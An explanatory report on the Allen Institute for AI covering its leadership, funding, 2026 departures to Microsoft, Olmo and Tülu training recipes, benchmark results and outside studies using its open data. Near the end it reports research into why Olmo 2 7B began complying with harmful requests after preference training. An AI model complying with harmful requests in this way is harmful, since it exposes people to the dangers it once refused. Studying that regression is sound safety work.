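# The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2): fully open models and the case for openness

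## What is Ai2, who has led it and who pays for it?

The Allen Institute for AI, known as Ai2, is a nonprofit research institute in Seattle that builds AI systems and publishes the materials used to build them. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, started it in 2014. Many scientists know it for Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research papers. AI researchers know it better for Olmo, a family of language models, and Tülu, a set of recipes and data for turning a raw language model into a usable assistant. Other teams work on robotics, climate modelling, satellite imagery and wildlife conservation. Ai2's mission, according to its *About us*, is "Building breakthrough AI to solve the world's biggest problems". Ai2 is separate from the Allen Institute, a bioscience institute in Seattle that Allen also founded, although his sister Jody chairs that institute and sits on Ai2's board.

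A language model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models, lets anyone download the weights but withholds the training data and the full recipe. The developer of a fully open model, such as Olmo, also releases the training data, code, evaluations and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. According to Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), open weights let people use and adapt a model, and the rest of the material lets them reproduce it and investigate why it behaves as it does.

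### Leadership

Allen picked Oren Etzioni to direct the institute in September 2013, before it opened, according to doc.surf's *Allen Institute for AI*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Etzioni had taught computer science at the University of Washington since 1991. He had also founded or co-founded several companies, among them Farecast, which Microsoft bought in 2008, and Decide, which eBay bought in 2013, as the Allen Institute's biography *Oren Etzioni* records. He ran Ai2 for nine years and stepped down as chief executive on September 30, 2022. He planned to stay on as a board member, an adviser and technical director of the AI2 Incubator, the institute's programme for start-ups, according to GeekWire's *Apple machine learning leader Ali Farhadi named CEO of Allen Institute*. (GeekWire is a Seattle technology news site, and most of the outside reporting on Ai2 comes from it.)

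Peter Clark then ran the institute on an interim basis for ten months. He is a founding member of Ai2 and has worked in AI for more than 30 years. He leads Aristo, which he describes on his web page as a 15-person team developing agents that can reason, explain themselves and keep improving, with scientific discovery as the main use.

In June 2023, Ai2 named Ali Farhadi, a computer vision specialist, as the permanent successor, and he took over on July 31 (Ai2, 2023). Farhadi had joined Ai2 in 2015 and co-founded Xnor.ai, a company that grew out of it. Apple bought Xnor.ai in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, and Farhadi led machine learning work at Apple before returning to Ai2.

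Farhadi narrowed Ai2's focus to three areas, the first of which was the open AI ecosystem. He told The Letter Two (2024) that Ai2 had spent its first decade proving it could be one of the best research institutes in AI, and that he now wanted it to do "fewer but bigger things". Output still rose. Ai2 released 111 models in 2024, GeekWire (2025) reported, and by the time Farhadi left, he counted more than 300 models and other releases, with more than 33 million downloads.

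On March 12, 2026, the board chair, Bill Hilf, told staff that Farhadi was leaving. Farhadi's last day was March 13. Hilf told GeekWire that the two had been discussing the change for about six months and that Farhadi wanted to do research at the frontier of large-scale AI, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Farhadi also gave up his board seat. The chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, who had worked with him at Xnor.ai and Apple, left too. Clark returned as interim chief executive.

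Hilf said the board wanted someone with scientific depth, experience running a nonprofit and a passion for open science, and he conceded that few people have all three. The search has been slow. Clark was still interim chief in September 2026, according to AI Engineer's profile of the institute, *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*. The headlines in Ai2's *Newsletter archive* include no announcement of a permanent successor through November 2026, eight months into Clark's second interim term.

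### Semantic Scholar

Ai2 launched Semantic Scholar in 2015, before any of its language models, as a search engine for computer science papers, and later extended it to every field of research. Semantic Scholar collects records from publishers, preprint servers and other indexes and merges the duplicates. Where it can get the full text of a paper, usually a PDF, software extracts the title, authors, body and list of references, then matches each reference to the record of the cited paper. These matches form a graph, a network in which each paper is a point and each citation is a link. In 2023 Ai2 said the graph had more than 200 million papers and 2.4 billion citation links.

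Two features use machine learning. One classifies how a paper uses each of its references, so readers can pick out the later papers that built on a piece of work from the many that mention it in passing. The other uses a language model to write one-sentence summaries, which the site labels "TLDR" (too long; didn't read), so readers can skim search results without opening each abstract.

Other researchers can query the graph through a free programming interface or download it in bulk. They use it to study how science develops and to build their own literature tools. With Semantic Scholar, Ai2 gave away the underlying data along with the finished product, as it later did with its language models. In December 2026, the site menu on Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* still listed Semantic Scholar among the institute's science projects, beside Asta, its newer set of AI tools for researchers.

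### Funding

Paul Allen's money has funded Ai2 for most of its existence, first through his company Vulcan, then through his estate after he died in 2018, and now through the Fund for Science and Technology. The fund, now Ai2's main backer, is a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen's instructions called for and that launched publicly in August 2025. Its fields include AI, bioscience and the environment. Its chief executive, Lynda Stuart, is a physician-scientist who previously led the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington. The fund was still filling senior posts a year after its launch. Bishop (2026) reported in *Tech Moves* in September that it had hired Jane Dietze of Brown University as its first chief investment officer.

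Ai2's new backer seems to have changed the terms of its funding. In March 2026 GeekWire, citing people with knowledge of the situation, reported that the fund was moving Ai2 from overall annual funding to a process based on proposals. Instead of receiving a budget and deciding how to divide it, Ai2 now has to propose particular pieces of work, each of which the fund can accept or decline. The same people expected the fund to favour real-world applications of AI over building open-source foundation models (large general-purpose models such as Olmo). They also said that all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded, so any effect on model building would come later.

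The fund's spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the move to proposals, replying that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its broader programme strategies. Two months later GeekWire described the move as having already happened. The evidence for it still comes from anonymous sources, and the claim about what the fund will favour is a forecast.

The reported preference for applied work looks less like a sudden turn given that Farhadi himself was steering towards applications before the fund's public launch. Early in 2025 he told GeekWire that Ai2 was trying to learn how to "fill in the gap from a model to a solution", and he gave cancer research as the main example. Applied work can also be open. The fund supports a biological design programme at the Allen Institute, the University of Washington and Fred Hutch Cancer Center, where researchers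 will build open models, datasets and tools, according to the Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*. The reported change puts general-purpose language models at risk because they have no single application to write into a proposal.

Ai2's largest known outside award pays for fully open models. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American basic research, and the chip maker Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, or OMAI. The NSF contributes $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. Ai2 is to build the models and train them on scientific data and literature ("multimodal" means they handle images and other data as well as text). The first applications are discovering new materials, predicting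 what proteins do, and addressing known weaknesses of language models. The NSF reasoned that powerful models now cost more to create and study than university laboratories can afford, which limits the questions academics can ask.

The NSF's share comes from a programme for mid-scale infrastructure, which covers projects too big for an ordinary research grant and too small to count as a national facility. Besides Ai2, the award supports teams at four public universities: Washington, New Mexico, New Hampshire and Hawaii at Hilo. Noah Smith, a senior research director at Ai2 and a professor at the University of Washington, leads the project.

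The first large purchase, a computing cluster outside Austin, Texas, went into service in May 2026. It uses Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, and a company called Cirrascale manages it for the institute. GeekWire called the launch the project's first big milestone. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) makes an economic case for spending the money on open work. By the institute's internal estimate, exploratory work takes up 82 percent of the effort of training a model in some cases, and the rest goes into the final model. Companies usually keep this exploratory work private, so their competitors spend money repeating it, but Ai2 publishes it. How much that saves depends on how many other groups would otherwise have run the same experiments, which the estimate does not cover.

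The award could not fund Ai2 on its own. The $152 million averages about $30 million a year over five years, and the partner universities take a share of that. A recent Ai2 advertisement for a *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation* offers a base salary of $166,000 to $250,000. If the 200 or so people at Ai2 earned the bottom of that range on average, their salaries alone would come to about $33 million a year. This is a rough guess from one job's salary range, but it shows why the Allen money matters so much, and why a change in its terms could unsettle people whose project had just won a large federal award.

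Google has given smaller sums for applied work. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reported in November that Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to adapt a Google weather model called NeuralGCM into an open-source tool for climate projections five to 50 years ahead. Ai2's plans include building in an ocean component, making the projections more dependable under hotter conditions, and publishing the training code. In an earlier deal, Ai2 was a donor alongside Google Cloud, and together they committed $20 million to the Cancer AI Alliance, a group of cancer centres led by Fred Hutch in Seattle (Google Cloud, 2025). Ai2 is in charge of developing the alliance's models.

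The same job advertisement mentions a "reinvigorated partnerships function", and the role includes building a system for deciding which partnerships to pursue. Ai2 would have less need for this role if it expected one patron to keep covering its whole budget.

### The departures of 2026

Less than two weeks after Farhadi's last day, GeekWire reported that he was joining Microsoft, along with Lebrecht and two of Ai2's research leaders, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi had co-led Olmo, and Krishna had led the development of Molmo, Ai2's models for images and video. Both had represented Ai2 at Nvidia's annual conference the week before, where Hajishirzi sat on a panel with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the future of open models.

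In May, GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* reported that the full group had at least ten people, including the core of the Olmo effort. The six new names were Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. The group joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team, which builds the company's own advanced models to depend less on OpenAI. By August Farhadi was leading that team, and in Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) he described its long-term mission as self-sufficiency.

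There are two accounts of why they left, and Hilf's is about cost. In March he said that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" and that a nonprofit struggles to do work on that scale. The board, he explained, had to consider if philanthropic money was best spent on chasing the technology giants. The figures support his account. If the Fund for Science and Technology paid out five percent of its assets a year, a common rate for American foundations, it would have about $155 million to spend across all its fields, while single companies spend billions on computing alone.

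GeekWire's unnamed sources said the fund's new terms also played a part. The two accounts are compatible, since a researcher who wants to train very large models has reason to leave if the institute cannot afford them, and more reason if the main funder would prefer something else. The timing is consistent with both, as six months of talks before March 2026 would have begun around September 2025, just after the fund's launch. But no one who left for Microsoft has publicly given the fund as a reason. Farhadi wrote only that he saw a chance to work on something "beyond what a frontier lab can do alone".

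An Ai2 spokesperson told GeekWire in May that there had been "a small number of departures" and that "Ai2's mission remains unchanged", with the institute still working on a fully open AI ecosystem and on AI for health, science and the environment. Ten people out of 200 is a small number, but it understates the loss because so many of them worked on one project and knew how to run it. Hilf had said in March that work on Olmo would continue, and his remarks about cost concerned only the largest models. Ai2 could therefore keep releasing fully open models without trying to match the biggest ones. It is unclear from either statement how large a model Ai2 will still try to train.

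Nathan Lambert left separately. He had joined in October 2023 and worked on post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, for Tülu 3, Olmo 2 and Olmo 3. He is also one of the best-known writers on open models, through his newsletter Interconnects, where he explained his departure in *Farewell Ai2*. After the release of Olmo 3 in November 2025, he wrote, "it was clear that some changes were coming", and he never got another big post-training project going. He expected the institute's research culture to last "through the rebuild", thought it had plenty of resources for good work, and urged his colleagues to stay as ambitious as possible. But he thought fully open recipes for post-training were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further back, and he wanted to help fix that from outside Ai2. In June 2026, he wrote in Interconnects' *State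 of the blog, mid-2026* that he expected to have more impact by building AI systems than by concentrating on commentary.

Ai2 had started rebuilding by then. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, had returned as the team's research lead by May 2026, and his plans included new model architectures, larger pretraining runs and reinforcement learning. Smith stayed at Ai2. Hajishirzi kept her professorship when she went to Microsoft, and Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page lists her as a co-principal investigator for the University of Washington. Ai2's headlines for October 2026 include a new version of the software it uses to train Olmo models, and on December 1 it released DR Tulu 2, a fully open research agent with four billion weights. Its headlines from September to November did not include a new flagship Olmo.

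## How does Ai2 build its models, and what does it release?

Ai2 released its flagship language model, Olmo 3, in November 2025 and an update, Olmo 3.1, in December. Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Ai2 first trains a base model, which can only continue a piece of text, and then post-trains it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage.

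### Earlier models

Ai2 released the first Olmo in early 2024, together with its training text, Dolma. Dolma contained three trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). To test it, the team trained a small model with 1.2 billion weights. *Dolma* (2024) reports that this model outperformed TinyLlama, the most comparable model of the time, on average and on four of eight tasks.

Olmo 2 came in sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. Its main novelty was a special data mix for the end of training, a stage Ai2 now calls mid-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that this mix significantly improved the models' scores on many benchmarks.

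Tülu 3, from November 2024, covers only post-training. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, first with 8 and 70 billion weights and later with 405 billion. They call the result fully open, but Llama is only open-weight, so the label fits only the part of the training that Ai2 did. Ai2's *Tülu 3 405B* describes "a consistent edge over DeepSeek V3", a leading Chinese open-weight model. Most of this edge came from safety tests. The largest Tülu 3 averaged 80.7 to DeepSeek's 75.9 when those tests were included, and 80.0 to 79.0 when they were not.

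### Collecting and filtering the text

Most of Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3, comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ai2 began with 252.6 billion documents gathered up to the end of 2024. It used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, very short or long documents, repetitive text and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Many of these were duplicates, since web crawlers revisit the same sites and websites copy one another. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies reduced that to 9.8 billion. Finally, Ai2 deleted repeated passages such as page headers and footers, which removed 14 percent of the remaining text.

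Ai2 then sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels. To decide how much of each topic to use, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, with 30 million weights each, on different mixtures. They measured how well each predicted the right answers to test questions, fitted a statistical model to the results, and chose the mixture with the best predicted score. That mixture contains far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. Quality determines how often a page appears. In one example, the team discards the worst 40 percent of pages and repeats the best 5 percent seven times.

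The collection also includes about 100 million academic PDFs. Ai2's crawler follows websites' instructions not to crawl them and does not bypass paywalls. The team used language models to find PDFs with personal information, and removed those that nobody meant to publish, such as bank statements. In the final mix, web pages supply 76 percent of the tokens, PDFs 14 percent and computer code 7 percent. The rest comes from mathematical web pages, the typesetting code of scientific papers, and encyclopaedias.

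### Training the base model

The table gives the amount of data at each stage for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering.

| Stage | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights | Data released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion tokens | Training mix, the 9.3-trillion-token pool behind it, and a small sample |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens | Two runs of 100 billion tokens, averaged | Training mix, the 2.2-trillion-token pool, and a small sample |
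| Long-context training | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | Training mix and the 639-billion-token pool |
| Supervised examples | 2.27 million | 2.25 million | Full set |
| Preference training | About 200,000 pairs | About 200,000 pairs | Full set |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | About 105,000 prompts | Full set |

Ai2 also released the intermediate checkpoints, the training logs, and the software for data filtering, training and evaluation. The pretraining mix is a reconstruction made after the run, and it includes every token the model saw.

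In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Pretraining takes more than 90 percent of the computing. Mid-training uses the same method on a small, selected mix of mathematics, code, questions with answers, and worked reasoning, much of it written by other language models. To test a candidate dataset with little computing, the team continues training a checkpoint on five billion tokens of it plus five billion tokens of web text, and compares the result with a run on web text alone.

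Mid-training accounts for less than 2 percent of the smaller model's tokens, but it raised that model's average on mathematics benchmarks from 23.5 to 59.8. Some of the gain comes from training on problems very similar to those in the benchmarks. For one dataset, the team generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark. The team tried to keep test questions out by using software to search the mid-training data for benchmark text, and found complete test or validation sets in datasets that other groups had published.

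The data mix also involves trade-offs between subjects. When the team tried a mix weighted towards mathematics, code and reasoning, scores in those areas rose, but scores on multiple-choice questions outside science fell from 77.4 to 69.6. The final mix is a compromise, but Ettinger and colleagues still report a slight drop from Olmo 2 in general knowledge, which they attribute to the emphasis on science and technology.

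Long-context training extends the context window, the amount of text the model can handle at once, from 8,192 tokens to 65,536. About a third of the data at this stage consists of long documents, mainly PDFs, and the rest repeats mid-training material so that the model keeps its other skills. This only partly works, as the larger model's average mathematics score fell from 69.7 to 61.4.

Training the 32-billion-weight model, including post-training, took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $2.75 million. This excludes most of the research behind the training recipe, which the team developed on models with 7 billion weights or fewer.

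### Post-training: the Tülu 3 recipe

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Think use the same three training stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to a large set of prompts.

Preference training comes next. The data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better than the other. For Tülu 3, the answers came from the model itself and from other models, and another language model judged them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. An older approach first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to increase the scores of the model's answers. Lambert and colleagues tried both and got similar results, but DPO took about four hours on one machine and the older approach took about 28 hours on two.

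The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that Tülu 3 introduced. Other researchers had already used the idea to improve mathematical skill, and Lambert and colleagues extended it to following instructions and made it part of a general recipe. In place of a reward model, a program checks whether the answer is right. Training looks for the weights that maximise

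E[v(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt and y is the model's response. π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. The reward v(x, y) equals α if the program confirms the answer, and zero otherwise. E means the average over responses that π produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from the frozen copy. It is the average, over π's responses, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for a response to π₀'s. β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. The team set α to 10 and, for the final 8-billion-parameter model, β to 0.05.

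Suppose a baker makes 7 trays of 12 rolls and sells 30 rolls. How many are left? The right answer is 84 − 30 = 54. The program finds the final number in the model's response and gives a reward of 10 if it is 54 and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, assume the model has only two possible responses, one that ends in 54 and one that leaves out the sale and ends in 84. At the start, it gives the right one 40 percent of the time, so its average reward is 4. Because the model has not drifted yet, the objective also equals 4.

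After some training, the model gives the right response 80 percent of the time, and its average reward is 8. The drift is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6), or about 0.33. Multiplying by 0.05 gives a penalty of about 0.02, so the objective is now 7.98.

The penalty is tiny here because the example has only two responses. Real responses can be hundreds of tokens long, and drift adds up across those tokens. If a model reached the same 80 percent with a drift of 20, the penalty would be 1 and the objective would fall to 7. The penalty therefore discourages changes that don't improve accuracy, such as odd phrasing or the loss of unrelated skills.

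Lambert and colleagues used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions that a program can check. On the 8-billion-parameter model, RLVR raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 84.3 to 87.6, but the average over all tests rose by only 0.4 points and the safety score fell by 1.7. The 70-billion model did not improve on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5. The 405-billion model gained more on the harder MATH problems, from 59.9 to 67.3. Lowering β, which let a model drift further, usually reduced its average score across all tests.

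### What Olmo 3 changed

Most of Olmo 3 Think's supervised training examples contain long chains of reasoning that Ai2 generated with other companies' models, QwQ-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba and DeepSeek R1. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes the recipe as distillation, which means training one model on the output of others.

Training on another model's answers eventually stopped helping. When the team trained a development version on more answers from Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead paired such answers with much worse ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights and used the pairs for preference training, the average rose to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than how good the better one is.

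For reinforcement learning, Ai2 adopted group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. It had already tried GRPO on Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from February 2025 that beat its predecessor on almost every test, according to Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct*. Suppose the model answers the bread-roll problem eight times and gets it right six times. Right answers now earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.75. Training makes the right answers, which score 0.25 above the average, more likely, and the wrong ones, which score 0.75 below it, less likely. If all eight are right, there is nothing to compare, so the software discards the group and moves on to another prompt.

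Olmo 3 also drops the KL penalty. The team found that training stayed stable without it, although they kept a separate limit on the size of each update. They widened the range of tasks too. Programs check mathematics, instruction following and code, while Qwen 3 32B grades general conversation on a scale from 0 to 1. The conversation rewards are therefore another model's scores rather than verification in the original sense. They were still useful because training on instruction following alone made the model worse at conversation, and the mixture prevented this.

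For Olmo 3.1 Think, Ai2 continued the same reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 chips, which would cost about $226,000 at $2 per chip per hour. The model's score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. Scores were still rising when the team ran short of computing power and stopped.

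Of the two other versions, Olmo 3 Instruct skips the long reasoning and gives shorter, quicker answers, while Olmo 3 RL-Zero is for research. Ai2 makes RL-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. To check whether the base model had already memorised the test questions, the team trained it with random rewards. Other researchers had seen scores rise under random rewards, which suggests memorisation, but Olmo's did not.

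### How Olmo 3 compares

Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3.1 Think against open-weight reasoning models of the same size. DeepSeek trained one of these, DeepSeek R1 32B, on the output of its larger R1 model.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 VL 32B | DeepSeek R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 78.8 | 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 84.8 | 79.5 |
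| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 88.3 | 96.1 | 69.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 61.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.1 | 88.0 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 55.1 | 23.8 |

Olmo was close to the best models of its size in mathematics but behind them in science, knowledge and logic. Its biggest lead was on IFBench, probably helped by reinforcement learning data that included instructions from IFBench's companion training set. Ai2's launch announcement, *Olmo 3*, describes the model as "narrowing the gap" with Qwen 3 32B while using about a sixth of the training tokens. This comparison overstates Olmo's efficiency because it leaves out the tokens used to train two Alibaba models that generated data for Olmo. Qwen 3 32B generated the better answers in Olmo's preference data, and the other model generated much of its reasoning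 data.

The gap seems to have widened since. In his farewell post on Interconnects in mid-2026, Lambert wrote that Ai2's work had been influential "despite obviously being far from the frontier in performance", even among models of similar size. He admitted that Ai2 had been too slow to react to reasoning models, and that the team had hoped to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025. He also judged that fully open post-training is falling further behind. He based this on the pace of other laboratories' releases and on two newer techniques, training models as agents and on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides a weaker one on the weaker model's own answers. He gave no measurements, but he had led much of this work at Ai2 and had little reason to play down its results.

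### Other makers of fully open models

Several other groups also release fully open models. Ettinger and colleagues list Marin, from Stanford; Apertus, from the Swiss AI initiative; K2-V2, from a group called LLM360; and Gaperon. Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight base model beats Marin's model of the same size on code and on mathematics, where it scores 61.9 to Marin's 49.3. It also beats Apertus on both, although the largest Apertus has 70 billion weights. Ettinger and colleagues write in their introduction that Olmo 3 outperforms K2-V2, which also has 70 billion weights, but their results include a K2-V2 checkpoint from January 2026 that scores 72.9 on mathematics, above Olmo 3's 61.9. Olmo 3 is still slightly ahead of it on code.

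Nvidia falls somewhere between open-weight and fully open. It releases the weights of its Nemotron models and publishes a good deal of training data, but not everything it trained on. Ai2 uses some of this data, including five billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers in Olmo 3's mid-training mix. Ettinger and colleagues still count Nemotron Nano, the Nvidia model in their comparison, as open-weight.

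### The releases of 2026

In 2026, Ai2 has worked mainly on small models, new designs and training software. Standard language models use attention layers, which compare each token with all the earlier ones and so need more memory as the text gets longer. Olmo Hybrid replaces many of these layers with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size.

Olmicro, from November 30, 2026, builds on this design, with 80 percent recurrent layers and 20 percent attention layers. It has five base models with 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents it as a successor to Pythia, a set of models from 2023 that researchers have used widely to study how language models learn. Ai2 trained all five models with the same three-stage recipe and released 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can see when an ability appears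 and whether it depends on model size. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight chips, which many university groups could manage.

The largest Olmicro averages 56.5 on Ai2's base-model tests, compared with 56.7 for SmolLM3 3B, which was trained on more than twice as many tokens. A trend line through the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. If such predictions hold up, researchers can test an idea on small models before training a large one.

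Ai2 may be preparing to train a larger model. In October 2026 it released Olmo-core 3, a redesign of its training software for large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and so need less computation to run than their size suggests. Ai2's recent headlines include no Olmo model larger than Olmo 3.

DR Tulu 2, the research agent that Ai2 released on December 1, addresses an area where Lambert thought open recipes were behind. The agent answers questions by searching and reading documents, sometimes running more than 100 searches in a single attempt. Training on the live web is slow and expensive, so Ai2 collected the pages in advance and built a simulated search engine. In its experiments, this cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52 and the average search wait per attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8. The agent has four billion weights and, according to Ai2,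 beat the strongest earlier open agent by an average of 9.7 points across ten benchmarks. It also beat an agent built on an Nvidia model with 120 billion weights. The results suggest that a small open model can do very well at a specialised task, even if general-purpose open models are behind.

Ai2 calls DR Tulu 2 fully open and lists the weights, method, training software and simulated environments as released. The list does not include pretraining data for the underlying model, so "fully open" may describe only the agent training, as it did with Tülu 3. Ai2 says in a headline that it is "open-sourcing" AstaBrief, an 8-billion-parameter model from October 2026 that writes scientific reports with citations, but the description below uses the more modest label "open-weights model". Ai2 also describes Bolmo, a family of models that read text as raw bytes instead of tokens, as fully open. The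 technique behind Bolmo appeared in *Nature* in October 2026.

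## What have outsiders learned from fully open models?

Researchers usually need a model's training data as well as its weights to find out whether a test question was in that data, or which examples produced a particular behavior. They often also need checkpoints from before and after a training stage. Several outside groups used Ai2's releases for this kind of work in 2026.

### Retraining Olmo 3

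Google engineers wanted to know whether their training software, MaxText, could reproduce a model that another group had trained on different hardware. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on Nvidia chips using PyTorch, a common programming framework. MaxText uses a different framework, JAX, and runs on Google's own chips, called TPUs. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the engineers repeated the first two training stages, pretraining and mid-training, for the 7-billion-weight model. They had written recipes for long-context training and post-training but had not yet run them.

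Their loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, followed Ai2's published curve throughout pretraining and matched it at the end. The new model also matched Ai2's on held-out evaluations, which use material absent from the training data. When the Google model seemed to be beating the original, these evaluations revealed a bug in the data-loading software and showed that the apparent gain was memorisation.

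The engineers relied on Ai2's data mix, training settings and logs. They also started from Ai2's "step-0" checkpoint, the weights before any training. To test whether the starting weights mattered, they began a separate run from their own random weights, and its loss stayed close to Ai2's for about 50,000 steps, or 3.5 percent of the full run. The byline includes "Ai2 Team", so this was not an independent audit, and Google has a commercial interest in showing that its chips can handle this training. The result is still good evidence that Ai2's published recipe for these two stages is complete. The engineers could not have done the work without the data, and they needed the logs to compare their loss curve with Ai2's.

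### Searching the training text

The simplest way to connect a model's answer with its training data is to look for the same words in both. Infini-gram is a search index built for this. It lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For "the cat sat on the mat", the list runs "cat sat on the mat", "mat", "on the mat", "sat on the mat", "the cat sat on the mat", "the mat". All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so software can find them quickly even among trillions of tokens. Ai2's OlmoTrace uses the index to find passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data, and shows the user the documents that contain them. A match proves that the passage was in the training data, but the model might have written the same sentence without that document, because many others made the same point in different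 words. A tutorial from the cloud company DigitalOcean therefore overstates what OlmoTrace does when it describes this as tracing text "back to its source". A document can also influence an answer without sharing a phrase with it.

Developers have the same problem keeping benchmark questions out of training data, since most of their filters look for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for examples that had the same content as benchmark questions but different wording. Most of the team works at Arb Research, a research consultancy. They converted a random 1 percent of the pretraining and mid-training data, along with the post-training data, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar meanings. They found the training texts closest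 to each benchmark question, then had one of Google's Gemini models judge whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the question.

They found at least one such duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the CodeForces competitive programming problems. None of the filters that Ai2, Anthropic and OpenAI have described removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates on its own. Some MBPP duplicates are to be expected, which makes that figure less damning. For example, one exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain one.

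The team then tested whether duplicates raise scores. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent, while the score on a related detective benchmark barely changed. Olmo was close to guessing on the detective benchmark, so this is weak evidence that the skill did not transfer. In a more realistic test, they included four rewritten versions of each question per 10,000 training examples, about the rate they had estimated for MBPP. That model scored 11.4 points higher on unseen questions than one trained without the duplicates. Part of that gap came from the model trained without duplicates getting worse late in training, but two of Alibaba's Qwen models showed gaps of 9.9 and 11.4 points without such a decline.

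The Qwen experiments combined Alibaba's open weights with examples from Olmo 3's supervised training data. Finding the duplicates also required Olmo's data. The search revealed that the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct mistakenly included exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that Ai2 uses to evaluate its models. Ai2 has since fixed this.

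Researchers can also search the training data to check whether a test appears in it. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a case study on reasoning about false beliefs, such as a character's mistaken idea of where an object is. The researchers used Olmo 2 because they could confirm that their test stories were not in its training data. They could also use the intermediate checkpoints to follow how this skill developed during pretraining.

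### Predicting what preference data will teach

Training-data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour. The direct test is to retrain the model without an example and see what changes, but doing this for millions of examples would take too much computation. Influence functions, a standard substitute, estimate the effect mathematically. According to *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), they still require a lot of computation, and they start from single test examples, which can bias the results.

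Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, uses a method that needs less computation. Its *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in early 2026, examines why Olmo 2 7B, after preference training, complied with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. The researchers measured the model's average internal activity for its answers from before and after this training, and subtracted one average from the other. They did the same subtraction for the better and worse answers in each of the 378,000 preference pairs, then ranked the pairs by how closely their difference matched the change in the model.

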